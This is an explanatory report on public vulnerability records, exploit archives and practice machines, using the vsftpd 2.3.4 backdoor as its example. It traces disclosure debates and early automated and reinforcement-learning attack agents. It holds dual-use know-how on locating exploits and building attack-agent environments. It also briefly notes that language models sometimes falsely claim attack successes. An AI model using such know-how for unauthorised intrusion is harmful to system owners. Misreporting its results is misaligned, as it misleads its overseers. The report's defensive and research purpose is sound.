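# Public vulnerability databases and deliberately vulnerable machines as training and test grounds for AI attack agents

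## What a vulnerability record, an exploit archive and a practice machine contain

A public vulnerability database catalogues known flaws in software. Security researchers also maintain public exploit archives, which collect code that takes advantage of such flaws, and public practice machines. A practice machine is a computer, usually a simulated one, with flawed software installed on purpose so that others can attack it legally. All of these were built for people to use. Administrators look up which programs to update, students practise, and penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, reuse old attack code. Researchers now also use the material to train and test attack agents, which are programs that choose and carry out the steps of an attack by themselves. Today these programs usually run on a language model.

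Whether this sharing helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on how much skill and time it takes to turn a public record into a working attack. Some flaws take a specialist weeks to exploit, while others can be exploited by anyone in a minute. The vsftpd backdoor of 2011 is one of the easy ones. It threatens almost nobody now, and it is a convenient example because it appears in a database, in the archives and on a practice machine.

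### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's files or run commands on a stranger's server. An administrator account whose password matches its user name is a vulnerability even if the code itself is fine.

A proof of concept is an input that triggers a vulnerability to show that it is real, often causing only a crash. An exploit is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as the ability to run the attacker's own code. The work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit varies widely. A crash may mean that a program has written data to the wrong place in memory, but an attacker who wants control must still determine what is written and where, despite the operating system's defences. FIRST, the US non-profit organisation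 that owns the standard severity score for vulnerabilities, grades public exploit code on four levels. "Unproven" means that no code is available. "Proof-of-concept" means that code exists but "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker". "Functional" means that the code works in most situations where the flaw exists. "High", the top grade, means that the code works in every situation or that the attack needs no code.

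A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not know about and so cannot patch. Once the flaw is public, it is an n-day for as long as some machines remain unpatched, and a very recent n-day is called a one-day. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on affected machines. During this gap, an attacker can read the public record and often the patch, which shows what the maintainers changed. A public database holds only flaws that someone has found and reported, so the attacks it assists are on n-days.

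### The vsftpd backdoor

vsftpd is a file server for Unix systems: users log in to it over a network to fetch and store files. In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into the site that hosted it and swapped the download of version 2.3.4 for an altered copy. The alteration was a backdoor, a hidden way in. A certain short sequence of characters in the user name made the server open a shell, which is a prompt for typing commands, and whoever connected to that shell had full control of the machine. The attacker needed no password.

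Threatpost's *Vsftpd FTP Server Download Site Compromised* reported the account of Chris Evans, the security researcher who created vsftpd. After a tip, Evans confirmed that the download was compromised and moved the project to another host. He wondered whether someone had done it for fun, because the intruder had not disguised the malicious code or made it report new victims.

Members of a public security mailing list worked out when the intrusion happened. HD Moore, the founder of the exploit toolkit Metasploit, pointed to a surviving backdoored copy on a server in Namibia. From the time stamps there, a list member who writes as Solar Designer dated the swap to between the afternoon of 30 June and the night of 1 July, and Moore accepted this result in *Re: vsftpd download backdoored* (2011). There was never an ordinary patch, because the official source code was not at fault. The remedy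 in Tenable's *vsftpd Smiley Face Backdoor* (2011), the documentation of a commercial scanner's check for the flaw, is to verify a legitimate copy of the source code and recompile it.

### The entry in the National Vulnerability Database

The public entry for a known vulnerability is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which has a unique number, in this case CVE-2011-2523. According to the *General FAQs* of NIST, the US standards institute, the MITRE corporation maintains the list of records under US government sponsorship. Numbering authorities, many of them software companies, assign the numbers and submit the descriptions. NIST runs a separate catalogue, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which usually takes in a new record within an hour. NVD analysts may then add a severity score, a flaw type and a list of affected products, which NIST calls enrichment. Since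 April 2026, they have done this only for records that meet certain priorities (NIST, 2026).

GCVE's *CVE-2011-2523* (2019) reproduces the bare record and the NVD entry on one page, which makes the analysts' contribution easy to pick out. Red Hat, the Linux company that acted as numbering authority, supplied one sentence of description, a product with its version, and six links. The field for the flaw type contains the text "UNKNOWN_TYPE", and the field for severity is empty. After enrichment the entry looks like this:

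| Field | Purpose | Content for CVE-2011-2523 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Summary of the flaw | Copies of vsftpd 2.3.4 downloaded between 30 June and 3 July 2011 contain a backdoor that opens a shell | Red Hat |
| References | Links to advisories, discussions and code | Six links, one with the tag "Exploit" | Red Hat; tags from NVD |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | Type of flaw, from a standard list | CWE-78, operating system command injection | NVD |
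| CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) | Affected products, in a form that programs can read | vsftpd 2.3.4; Debian Linux 8, 9 and 10 | NVD |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Severity from 0 to 10 | 9.8, critical | NVD |

The references are often more useful to an attacker than the description. The link tagged "Exploit" leads to the archive Packet Storm, so a reader of the US government's entry can reach working attack code in one click.

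The flaw type, CWE-78, fits vsftpd poorly. It covers programs that pass outside input into an operating system command without first removing characters that could change the command's meaning. That is a programmer's oversight, but in vsftpd an intruder planted code. NIST's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* explains that NVD analysts choose from a reduced version of the CWE list, which may be why they chose a label that is close but not exact.

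The product list has worse problems. CPE identifies software by name and version, and the clean and altered downloads were both numbered 2.3.4. The download date distinguishes them, but it appears only in the prose description, which an automatic inventory tool will not read. The Debian entries are wrong by Debian's account. The project's security team notes in Debian's *CVE-2011-2523* that the backdoored version was never in the Debian archive. The most likely source of the error is the link to that page among the references, though NIST gives no explanation.

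Such errors result from how NIST makes the entries. NIST's *General Information* (2022) states that the NVD does not test vulnerabilities. Its staff work from the description, the links and any other public information they can find, and NIST assumes the worst case where facts are missing or conflict. That policy suits an administrator who would rather check a machine unnecessarily than miss a vulnerable one, but it is less useful to a researcher or program trying to rebuild the vulnerable system from the entry alone. Anyone who installed Debian 10 based on this product list would get a computer without the flaw.

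### What the score of 9.8 measures

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines two quantities, the damage that a successful attack does and the ease of carrying it out. For damage, an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is High here, since the attacker can read everything, change everything and switch the machine off, and FIRST assigns High the value 0.56. What remains of each property is therefore 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. For ease, the analyst rates four things: the attack works over a network (0.85), it is not complex (0.77), it needs no prior privileges (0.85) and no action by a legitimate user (0.85). The equations, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also sets out, then give:

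- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. This form of the equations applies when the attack stays within the component that has the flaw; a different form covers attacks that also affect other components. A committee at FIRST chose the constants, which have no physical meaning, to fit its own judgement of severity. It sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then adjusted the formula with consultants' help until the scores roughly matched its judgement, accepting an error of half a point.

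The inputs also depend on judgement. Red Hat's *CVE-2011-2523* gives the same flaw a score of 8.1, or "high", while NVD rates it "critical". The whole difference comes from attack complexity, which Red Hat rates as high. This replaces 0.77 with 0.44 and lowers exploitability to 2.22. Red Hat marks its score as preliminary and gives no reason. Perhaps its analysts were considering that a victim must have downloaded the file during a few particular days. Under FIRST's rules, however, analysts should assume that the target is already in the vulnerable state, which supports NVD's rating.

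That assumption is also why a severity score is a bad guide to the likelihood of attack. The score measures how easy an attack would be and how bad the result would be if an attacker targeted a machine with the flaw. It doesn't account for how many such machines exist or whether anyone tries to attack them. FIRST's CVSS user guide has a section titled "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warns against using the score as the only tool for assessing risk.

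CVSS has an optional multiplier for the state of public exploit code, with four grades from "unproven" to "high". It has little effect on the score. A flaw scored 9.8 would drop to 9.0 if no exploit code existed, which is still critical. NIST does not assess the metrics that change over time, so the NVD's score for a flaw does not change when someone publishes an exploit for it.

Two other public resources directly address the likelihood of exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* describes as covering flaws with evidence of active exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that produces a daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit a given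 flaw within the next 30 days.

EPSS and KEV give different signals about the vsftpd backdoor. OpenCVE's *CVE-2011-2523* (2019), a tracking page with current figures, shows an EPSS probability of 96.2% and no KEV listing. Both can be right, because EPSS is trained on exploitation attempts, and automated scanners and beginners will keep trying a famous, easy attack whether or not the target has the flaw. For a KEV listing, CISA wants evidence of real exploitation and a remedy that organisations still need to apply, and few can still be running a download that disappeared after a few days in 2011. An EPSS score can also change when the flaw does not. CVE Find's *CVE-2011-2523* (2019) lists 39.5% for the same backdoor, apparently from an earlier version of the model.

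### What the exploit archives hold

An entry in an exploit archive is mostly code, with a short header. In the Exploit-DB entry *vsftpd 2.3.4* (HerculesRD, 2021), the header lists a title, a date, the author's pseudonym, the affected version, the CVE number and the test system, given only as "debian". Debian never distributed the backdoored version, so the author presumably had to obtain the altered copy and install it by hand. The header omits that work, along with a severity score, a remedy and any help in telling a vulnerable server from a clean one of the same version.

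Metasploit packages its exploits more uniformly. Each is a module with a standard set of options, so a user who has learned to run one can run most of the others without understanding the flaw. Packet Storm's *VSFTPD 2.3.4 Backdoor Command Execution* (2011) is a copy of the Metasploit module for this backdoor, and the module has the toolkit's highest reliability rank. The description in that early version dates the backdoor only to "sometime before July 3rd". The current description from Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, gives the narrower dates from the mailing list.

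Working attack code for the backdoor appeared a week before its CVE number and more than eight years before its full record, the reverse of the order one would expect. Evans announced the backdoor on 3 July 2011. The Metasploit module is dated 4 July, Exploit-DB had its first entry on 5 July, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2011-2523* (2019), and Tenable released its scanner check on 6 July. Josh Bressers assigned the CVE number on 11 July, in *Re: vsftpd download backdoored* (2011), after a list member had argued that a number would make the flaw easier to refer to. The full record followed in November 2019. This is an extreme case, because the intruder had already built the backdoor and an exploit only had to trigger it. But it shows that attacks can become possible well before a record is published.

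Defenders use the same code. *Script ftp-vsftpd-backdoor* documents a check in Nmap, a popular network scanner, that tests a server for the backdoor by triggering it and running one harmless command, which the user can replace with another. When a version number cannot reveal a flaw, this is the only conclusive test from outside, and it is technically an exploit.

### Practice machines and their relatives

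Metasploitable 2 gives someone who has the record and the exploit a system to attack. It is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on an ordinary one, with an old version of Ubuntu Linux and many flaws. Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* (2012) recommends it for practising on vulnerabilities "that you might find in a production environment", and says that, unlike other practice machines, it focuses more on the operating system and network services than on custom applications.

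The backdoored vsftpd is among those services. Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* explains where the backdoor came from, how to trigger it and what the attacker then sees. It gives no severity, remedy or CVE number. Without the CVE number, a reader would have to search for the database entry by product name.

vsftpd also has plenty of company there. A scan in the guide finds 30 open network ports, and the guide notes that nearly every service behind them offers a way in. Besides two more planted backdoors there are services with careless settings, accounts with guessable passwords and several web applications that are vulnerable by design. One of these, Mutillidae, has adjustable difficulty, three levels of hints and a button that restores its database after an attack has damaged it. No real server looks like this. On Metasploitable 2 an attacker who tries things at random will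 soon get in, and there is no defender to notice the noise.

Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable* (2010) describes a disk mode for the first version of the machine that discards every change on restart, and advises users to keep the machine off the corporate network. Rapid7's *Metasploitable3* (2016) mentions that the machines have been used for network-attack training, exploit development, software testing, job interviews and sales demonstrations.

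Three other designs serve similar ends, and success on one does not carry over to the next.

A capture-the-flag task is a competition puzzle. Its makers hide a secret string, the flag, where a player can reach it only by solving the puzzle, so submitting the flag proves success. They often build the puzzle around an invented security flaw that has no CVE record and does not resemble flaws in commercial software.

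Other makers reproduce a single CVE in a container, a package that holds one program and the files it needs. TeachEngineering's *Teacher Guide*, for school classes that run Metasploitable 2 in a container, explains that a container relies on its host's operating system, unlike a virtual machine. Containers are therefore small and quick to start, and a researcher can run hundreds side by side. The attacker faces real software with a documented flaw, but knows roughly where to look.

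A simulated network connects several machines. The attacker's goal is on a machine it cannot reach directly, so it has to break into another one first and find passwords or further flaws along the way. Some simulated networks run real software on every machine. In others, the machines exist only as entries in a model, and "exploit this server" is a single move with a fixed chance of success. An agent trained on such a model may learn which machine to attack and when, but not how to carry out the exploit.

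### What an agent needs beyond the record

A person can read the entry for CVE-2011-2523, follow the link, download Metasploitable 2 and see whether the attack works. Before an agent can be trained or tested on the same flaw, somebody has to assemble those pieces into an environment, which is a runnable, resettable copy of vulnerable software with an automatic check of success.

The software has to be running in exactly the affected version, and as the NVD's product list showed, a record may be little help with that. The agent also needs a connection to the target, tools to send it input, and output it can read. Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2* describes a similar requirement for human testers, who need a copy of Metasploit that can reach a vulnerable target. Resetting the machine matters more for agents than for people, because training can take thousands of attempts, and an attempt that leaves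 behind a way in or a broken service changes the test for the next one.

Checking whether an attack succeeded is the hardest part to get right. A person can see when a shell opens, but a program needs a rule. That rule cannot rely on the agent's own report, because language models sometimes claim successes they have not had. One option is to place a secret in a file that only the administrator can read and ask the agent for it. On Metasploitable 2, returning the secret would prove that the agent gained control but not that it used the vsftpd backdoor, because the machine has many other ways in. A differential check avoids this problem by running the same input against two versions of the software. It passes only if the input triggers the flaw in the unpatched version and not in the patched one. For vsftpd, the two versions could be the altered and clean copies of 2.3.4.

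Researchers call the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and results on one task a trajectory. With a reliable check of success, they can train a model on the trajectories that succeeded. But a flaw as famous as this one is nearly worthless as a test. Rapid7's guide, the Metasploit module and many copies of both have been online for years, so a language model's training data very probably includes the solution. Researchers call it contamination when a test's answers, or close hints to them, are in a model's training data or within its reach online. An agent that breaks into vsftpd 2.3.4 may have worked out the attack from the record or only remembered the guide, and passing the check doesn't show which.

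## 1999 to 2021: building the public collections and arguing over exploit code

Anyone can look up how to use the vsftpd backdoor because, by 2011, security researchers routinely published vulnerability records, exploits and practice targets. This custom took decades to develop, and people in the field argued about it throughout.

### From a guarded list to open collections

Jerome Saltzer, a computer scientist at MIT, compiled one of the first vulnerability lists in the early 1970s. It covered Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, and had two parts. Saltzer's *Repaired Security Bugs in Multics* (1973) describes five flaws that the developers had already fixed. He wanted colleagues to discuss how each one had got into the system, why nobody had caught it earlier and whether it belonged to a larger class of flaws. Saltzer put the flaws that were still open in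 *List of Multics Security Holes* (1973), which he sent to twelve named people, asking them not to pass it on without telling him. In *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6*, Hunt (1974) argued that controlling the list would let the staff fix holes on a schedule instead of in a rush, but also thought it important that legitimate users could get a copy.

This could work for one system at a few known sites. By the late 1990s there were thousands of products and many lists of flaws, each with its own names, so a customer could not easily tell whether two security scanners had found the same flaw or different ones. MITRE launched CVE in September 1999 to give every flaw a single shared name, starting with 321 entries from several older databases. In 2005 NIST replaced ICAT, its searchable catalogue of CVE entries, with the NVD.

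At first, exploits circulated mostly on mailing lists and personal websites, in whatever form their authors had written them. HD Moore started Metasploit in 2003 to put them into one reusable framework, and Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. The hacker group milw0rm opened a public exploit archive in 2004. Offensive Security, a company that trains penetration testers, took over the collection in 2009 and turned it into Exploit-DB. By 2023 it held about 45,000 entries from more than 9,000 contributors.

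People with an exploit still needed a lawful target to use it on. In the early 2000s OWASP, a non-profit organisation for web security, released WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application with built-in lessons. Ryan Dewhurst's Damn Vulnerable Web Application followed late in the decade, and Metasploitable in 2010. From 2012, VulnHub collected virtual machines that volunteers had made vulnerable, and many players posted full solutions. Hack The Box, which opened in 2017, hosts the machines itself and asks players to keep their solutions private until a machine retires. This rule protects the competition between human players and also keeps solutions to the newest machines off the open web.

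### The dispute over full disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing everything known about a flaw, sometimes including an exploit, whether or not a patch exists. The usual alternative was to tell the vendor or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which later issued an advisory with enough detail for users to protect themselves. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe the two camps. Supporters of full disclosure held that instant publication pushes vendors to release patches early, while opponents held that it leaves users defenceless until a patch is out. SecurityFocus stopped listing exploit code in January 2003, although it ran the full-disclosure mailing list Bugtraq.

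Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, was the best-known defender of full disclosure. In a 2007 essay for *CSO* magazine, he argued that vendors have little reason to pay for fixing a flaw they can keep quiet, because customers bear most of the damage when attackers exploit it. Before full disclosure became normal, he wrote, companies ignored researchers' reports or threatened to sue, and they dismissed flaws announced without details as theoretical. Publishing the details created bad press, which gave vendors a reason to pay for a fix. It also let administrators test their own systems and other researchers learn from the mistake.

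Schneier knew that publication also helps attackers. According to Arora and colleagues, he argued in an earlier essay, from 2000, that customers' losses depend on both how long a flaw stays unpatched and how intense the attacks are. Publication can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings more attacks, provided it shortens the exposure enough.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2004) questioned whether the large effort that goes into finding and patching flaws reduces harm at all. His argument begins with a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw and tells no one. Rescorla wrote on a cryptography mailing list that there is no reason to expect any intrusions from that. Attackers have to learn of the flaw first, either by finding it themselves or by reading the researcher's announcement.

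A small formula makes the comparison concrete. Let p be the chance that attackers would eventually find the flaw on their own. If they do, they cause some harm S while the flaw is secret. Then somebody notices, the flaw becomes public, and other attackers cause further harm D before everyone has patched. If the researcher publishes now, S never happens but D certainly does. Publication therefore reduces expected harm only if

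p × (S + D) > D, or p > D / (S + D).

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, p must exceed 50%. If they would do a quarter as much, because fewer people know about the flaw, p must exceed 80%. Few individual flaws would pass that test unless researchers and attackers tend to find the same ones.

Publication could still be worthwhile if steady bug-hunting left software with noticeably fewer flaws to find. Rescorla looked for such a decline in the public vulnerability data and found no clear sign of one. This doesn't prove there was no decline, since the data were noisy and the rate at which people report flaws also depends on how hard they look.

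Readers of the mailing list disputed the premises. Simon (2004) said that long experience pointed to a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those that others find, which would make p large. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. Tödtmann (2004) challenged the assumption that secret exploitation stays small, imagining a group of attackers who release a worm like Code Red or Slammer, which spread by themselves to huge numbers of computers. This is a fair objection to a small S, but the real Code Red and Slammer both used flaws that were already public and had patches, so their damage belongs under D. Another participant, Ariel Waissbein of the firm Core Security, pointed out that the field can study its errors and find general remedies for them, a benefit that the formula omits and that Saltzer had wanted from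 the Multics list.

The RAND Corporation published evidence on rediscovery more than a decade later. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presented data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, most of them for flaws that were not publicly known. The accompanying RAND report estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Taken at face value, this is a low p, which supports Rescorla's argument. But the exploits came from people who wanted to keep them and had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. The estimate also counts only rediscoveries that became public, so it misses any attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

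### Whether publication brought more attacks

An attacker also has to decide whether a flaw is worth the trouble, and Arora and colleagues modelled that decision. The attacker pays a fixed cost C₀ to write or obtain an exploit, then a small cost c for each attack, up to a maximum of κ attacks. Suppose that a share n of computers has the flaw, that owners have patched a share θ of those, and that each success is worth ρ. Attacking pays when

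κ × [ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀.

Publication lowers C₀, because information and code spread. It also prompts owners to patch or take other precautions, which makes each attack less likely to succeed. These two effects work against each other, so the researchers examined data.

They used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic sent to them is suspect. The machines logged all incoming traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 CVE entries at random and counted the attempts to exploit each one by matching the traffic against known attack signatures. At any given time, each flaw was still secret, public without a patch, or public with one.

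In the simplest comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. Neither figure is reliable. Attacks on public but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the results table records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25 and the effect of a patch to almost nothing. A more elaborate regression that accounts for the ages of the flaw and the patch implies that patching prevents about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to believe when the average flaw in each group drew fewer than one. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a burst against one or two of them can change every average.

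Two other observations hold up better. The honeypots recorded attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published, which suggests that attackers sometimes find flaws first, as Simon supposed. Also, the first attack came on average 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers use patches to learn how to build exploits. The delays are rough estimates, because the honeypots recorded for only about nine weeks in a year, but the inference is plausible given what a patch reveals about a flaw.

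Schneier's claim about vendors has firmer support. A 2005 study by Arora and three co-authors, using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, found that early disclosure led vendors to patch sooner and that they were quickest to patch flaws CERT/CC had disclosed. The 2010 version estimated that disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. CERT/CC may have handled more serious flaws than the mailing lists did, which would partly explain why vendors patched its disclosures faster. Vendors also had a financial motive to respond, since a separate 2005 study found that their market value fell after vulnerability announcements.

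A faster patch from the vendor helps only if customers install it. Research on this later step is less favorable to full disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the target population than attacks on flaws disclosed through a limited process.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* examined exploit code for CVEs from 2017 to 2020. It used exploitation data from several sources and patching data from nearly 500 organisations, obtained through Kenna Security, which sells advice on what to patch first. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaw. The slower patching contradicts the hope that public exploit code frightens administrators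 into acting.

However, nobody chose at random which flaws had exploit code released early. Researchers and criminals may both write code first for popular products or for flaws already under attack, which would see early attacks anyway. The 98 days therefore probably overstate the harm done by the code itself. An earlier volume with the same weakness, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), followed 473 exploited flaws from 2019 and estimated that attackers had the momentum for about nine of the 15 months it covered, or 12 when exploit code preceded the patch.

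### How well the public collections predicted attacks

Attackers never used most of the flaws in the public databases. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested how well a database entry, a severity score or a public exploit predicts a real attack. They took their evidence of real attacks from public data by the antivirus company Symantec, whose products had detected exploits for 1,277 CVEs. They compared this list with the NVD, Exploit-DB and their own catalogue of exploit kits, attack packages that criminals buy on the black market.

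| Collection | Number of flaws | Share attacked | Share attacked if score was 6 or more | Share attacked if score was below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 114 | 75.7% | 81.7% | 20.0% |
| Exploit-DB | 8,122 | 4.1% | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| NVD | 49,599 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The third column leaves out flaws that also appear in a smaller collection, so the Exploit-DB figure covers only those that were not in a kit. The last two columns come from a case-control comparison. Allodi and Massacci repeatedly drew random samples of flaws with damage ratings similar to those of the attacked flaws, then checked whether the score still distinguished attacked flaws from ignored ones. This keeps the many trivial flaws from making the score look better or worse than it is.

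A public exploit was a poor sign that attackers would use a flaw. Exploit-DB and the Symantec list shared only 393 flaws, so Exploit-DB lacked more than two thirds of the flaws that attackers were using, and most of what it held never appeared in an attack. The severity score also produced many false alarms. In the NVD sample, about three quarters of the flaws that nobody attacked scored 6 or more. About a fifth of the flaws that attackers did use scored below 6.

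Allodi and Massacci conclude that patching by score alone reduces risk by only 3 or 4 percentage points. This slightly understates the score's value. Flaws with a score of 6 or more were over three times as likely to be attacked as those below 6, and the difference in percentage points is small mainly because attacks of any kind were rare. The score had some value for deciding which flaws to patch first, though it was no use for deciding which to leave unpatched.

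The archive was also skewed towards easy targets. In the CVSS ratings, 71% of the flaws in Exploit-DB had low attack complexity, against 57% in the Symantec data and 32% in the kits. The kit makers took on harder flaws, mostly when success would give them complete control of the victim's machine. A test built from Exploit-DB therefore uses easier flaws than the ones criminals chose to work on.

Symantec's data limit these findings. They record whether an exploit for a flaw ever turned up, but not how often, and they come from the computers of people who buy antivirus software. An attack on one chosen company would probably not appear in them. Exploit kits infect ordinary users who visit a malicious web page, which is the kind of attack antivirus products are designed to detect, and this probably accounts for some of the 76%.

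### The time and skill an exploit took

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) tracked 75,807 CVEs over six years to see how many got public exploit code in two common repositories. Only 3,164 had it by the end, and 4.1% had it within a year of publication. Allodi and Massacci's totals imply a much higher share, about one in six, but their data went back to the years when milw0rm was collecting exploits. The newer count also misses code on personal pages and exploits that attackers kept private, so it is a lower bound on the number of exploits that exist.

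The defenders of openness in these years assumed, though they seldom said so, that turning a record into a working exploit took scarce expertise and usually weeks. If that was true, a public record warned every administrator at once, while only a few attackers could act on it, and not immediately. The 4.1% figure is consistent with this assumption, because for most flaws nobody had published an exploit that an unskilled attacker could copy.

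The evidence on time is more mixed. The RAND report, using data from skilled professionals, put the median time to develop an exploit at 22 days. The delays of 16 and 40 days on the honeypots are roughly comparable. But Householder and colleagues found that when a flaw did get public exploit code, the median delay after the CVE's publication was only two days, though the mean was 91. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, likewise reports that most public exploits appear within a week of the patch.

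These numbers can all be right because they count from different starting points. RAND measured working time. The other two studies measured the gap between an official date and the appearance of code, but the person who wrote the exploit had often known about the flaw for longer than that. Sometimes the same person found the flaw, wrote the exploit and waited for the vendor before publishing both. For vsftpd, the code appeared before the official date. A short gap therefore does not show that someone new to the flaw could build an attack from the public record within days, and none of these studies tested that. Researchers began testing it with language models in 2024.

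### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws in Exchange, its mail server software. Attackers were already using them, and within days several groups were breaking into unpatched servers around the world. On 10 March the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, owned by Microsoft since 2018. GitHub took it down within hours. GitHub acknowledged that such code is useful for education and research, but said this example broke its rules because it concerned a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

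Many security researchers objected that GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products, including those in Metasploit, but had removed this one, which embarrassed GitHub's owner, eight days after the patch. Others thought the removal was reasonable because tens of thousands of servers were still vulnerable. The code contained errors and did not run as posted, so it would have saved time for people with the skill to fix it but been little use to anyone else.

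GitHub put new rules out for comment in April and adopted them in June. They explicitly allow research that can serve both attack and defence, including exploits and malware samples, but forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks. In rare cases, GitHub may restrict an item to disrupt a campaign that is using the site to deliver its exploits or malware. It usually does this by putting the item behind a login, and the owner can appeal. How much work the code would save someone who copies it is not a factor. Under these rules, the Exchange proof of concept would probably have stayed up unless attackers had been fetching it from GitHub during their attacks.

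## 2016 to 2024: the first automated attackers on practice machines

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for fully automated systems, in Las Vegas. The seven finalists had to find flaws in programs that were new to them, prove each flaw with an input that exploited it, and patch their own copies. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. The same week it played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

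DARPA commissioned the programs for DECREE, an operating system that existed only for the contest, and had flaws planted in them. Linux offers programs hundreds of services, such as opening a file or starting another program, but DECREE offered only seven, which kept the programs simple enough for automatic analysis. Software for DECREE does not run on Windows or Linux, so exploits from the contest were useless against real computers.

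The referee was also automatic. To prove a flaw, a system had to either force values specified by the referee into the processor, which shows control of the program, or read part of a secret that the referee had placed in memory. DARPA therefore already had the isolated targets and reliable check of success that later researchers would need to train attack agents. But the flaws were new, so no CVE record described them. The finalists found them mainly by fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs until it crashes, and by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to a given point in the code. Because the contest tested the discovery of new flaws, it gave no evidence of how quickly a machine can turn a published record into an attack.

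Erdődi and Zennaro (2020), in *Modelling web hacking for reinforcement learning*, credit the contest with raising interest in artificial players for capture-the-flag competitions. They explain that such competitions suit machine learning because the target usually does not change, every move is digital, and the flag shows clearly whether the player has won. A real intrusion, by contrast, may involve tricking an employee and often has no clear end.

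### Penetration testing as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to prefer the actions that lead to more reward.

Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to attacks on computer networks. It was a student thesis at the University of Queensland, and Schwartz published a paper under the same title with the supervisor, Hanna Kurniawati, in 2019. Earlier programs for planning attacks needed either a complete map of the network and its flaws or a table of how likely each exploit was to work. Both go out of date as software changes. A learning agent can discover from experience which exploits work, provided somebody defines three things for it:

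- **State:** what the attacker knows. For each machine, this covers whether the attacker can reach it, whether the attacker has broken into it, and whether each service (a program that answers over the network) is present, absent or unknown.
- **Actions:** a scan of each machine, plus an exploit for each service on each machine. A scan always reveals the services. An exploit can succeed only if the service is there and no firewall blocks the way, and even then it may fail by chance.
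- **Reward:** the value of any machine the agent has just broken into, minus the cost of the action.

Schwartz's main test networks had 16 machines and five exploitable services, which gave an agent 16 × (1 + 5) = 96 possible actions. Two machines held sensitive documents and were worth 10 points each, and each action subtracted 1 point. An agent had to break into at least three machines to reach both, so the best possible total was 20 − 3 = 17. Even in a network this small, the attacker's knowledge of the services alone can take 3⁸⁰ different forms, or about 10³⁸.

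The agents used Q-learning. They kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrected it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries others to find out whether they are better.

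Learning this way takes a great many attempts, so Schwartz built a simulator instead of using real machines. It ran 17,000 to 126,000 actions a second, depending on network size. For comparison, Schwartz attacked a real copy of Metasploitable through the vsftpd 2.3.4 backdoor. Scanning one port took a quarter of a second, and the exploit took three to five seconds by stopwatch. In the simulator, one agent completed about 241,000 practice attacks in two minutes. With three exploits per attack at three seconds each, the same practice on real machines would have taken about 25 days.

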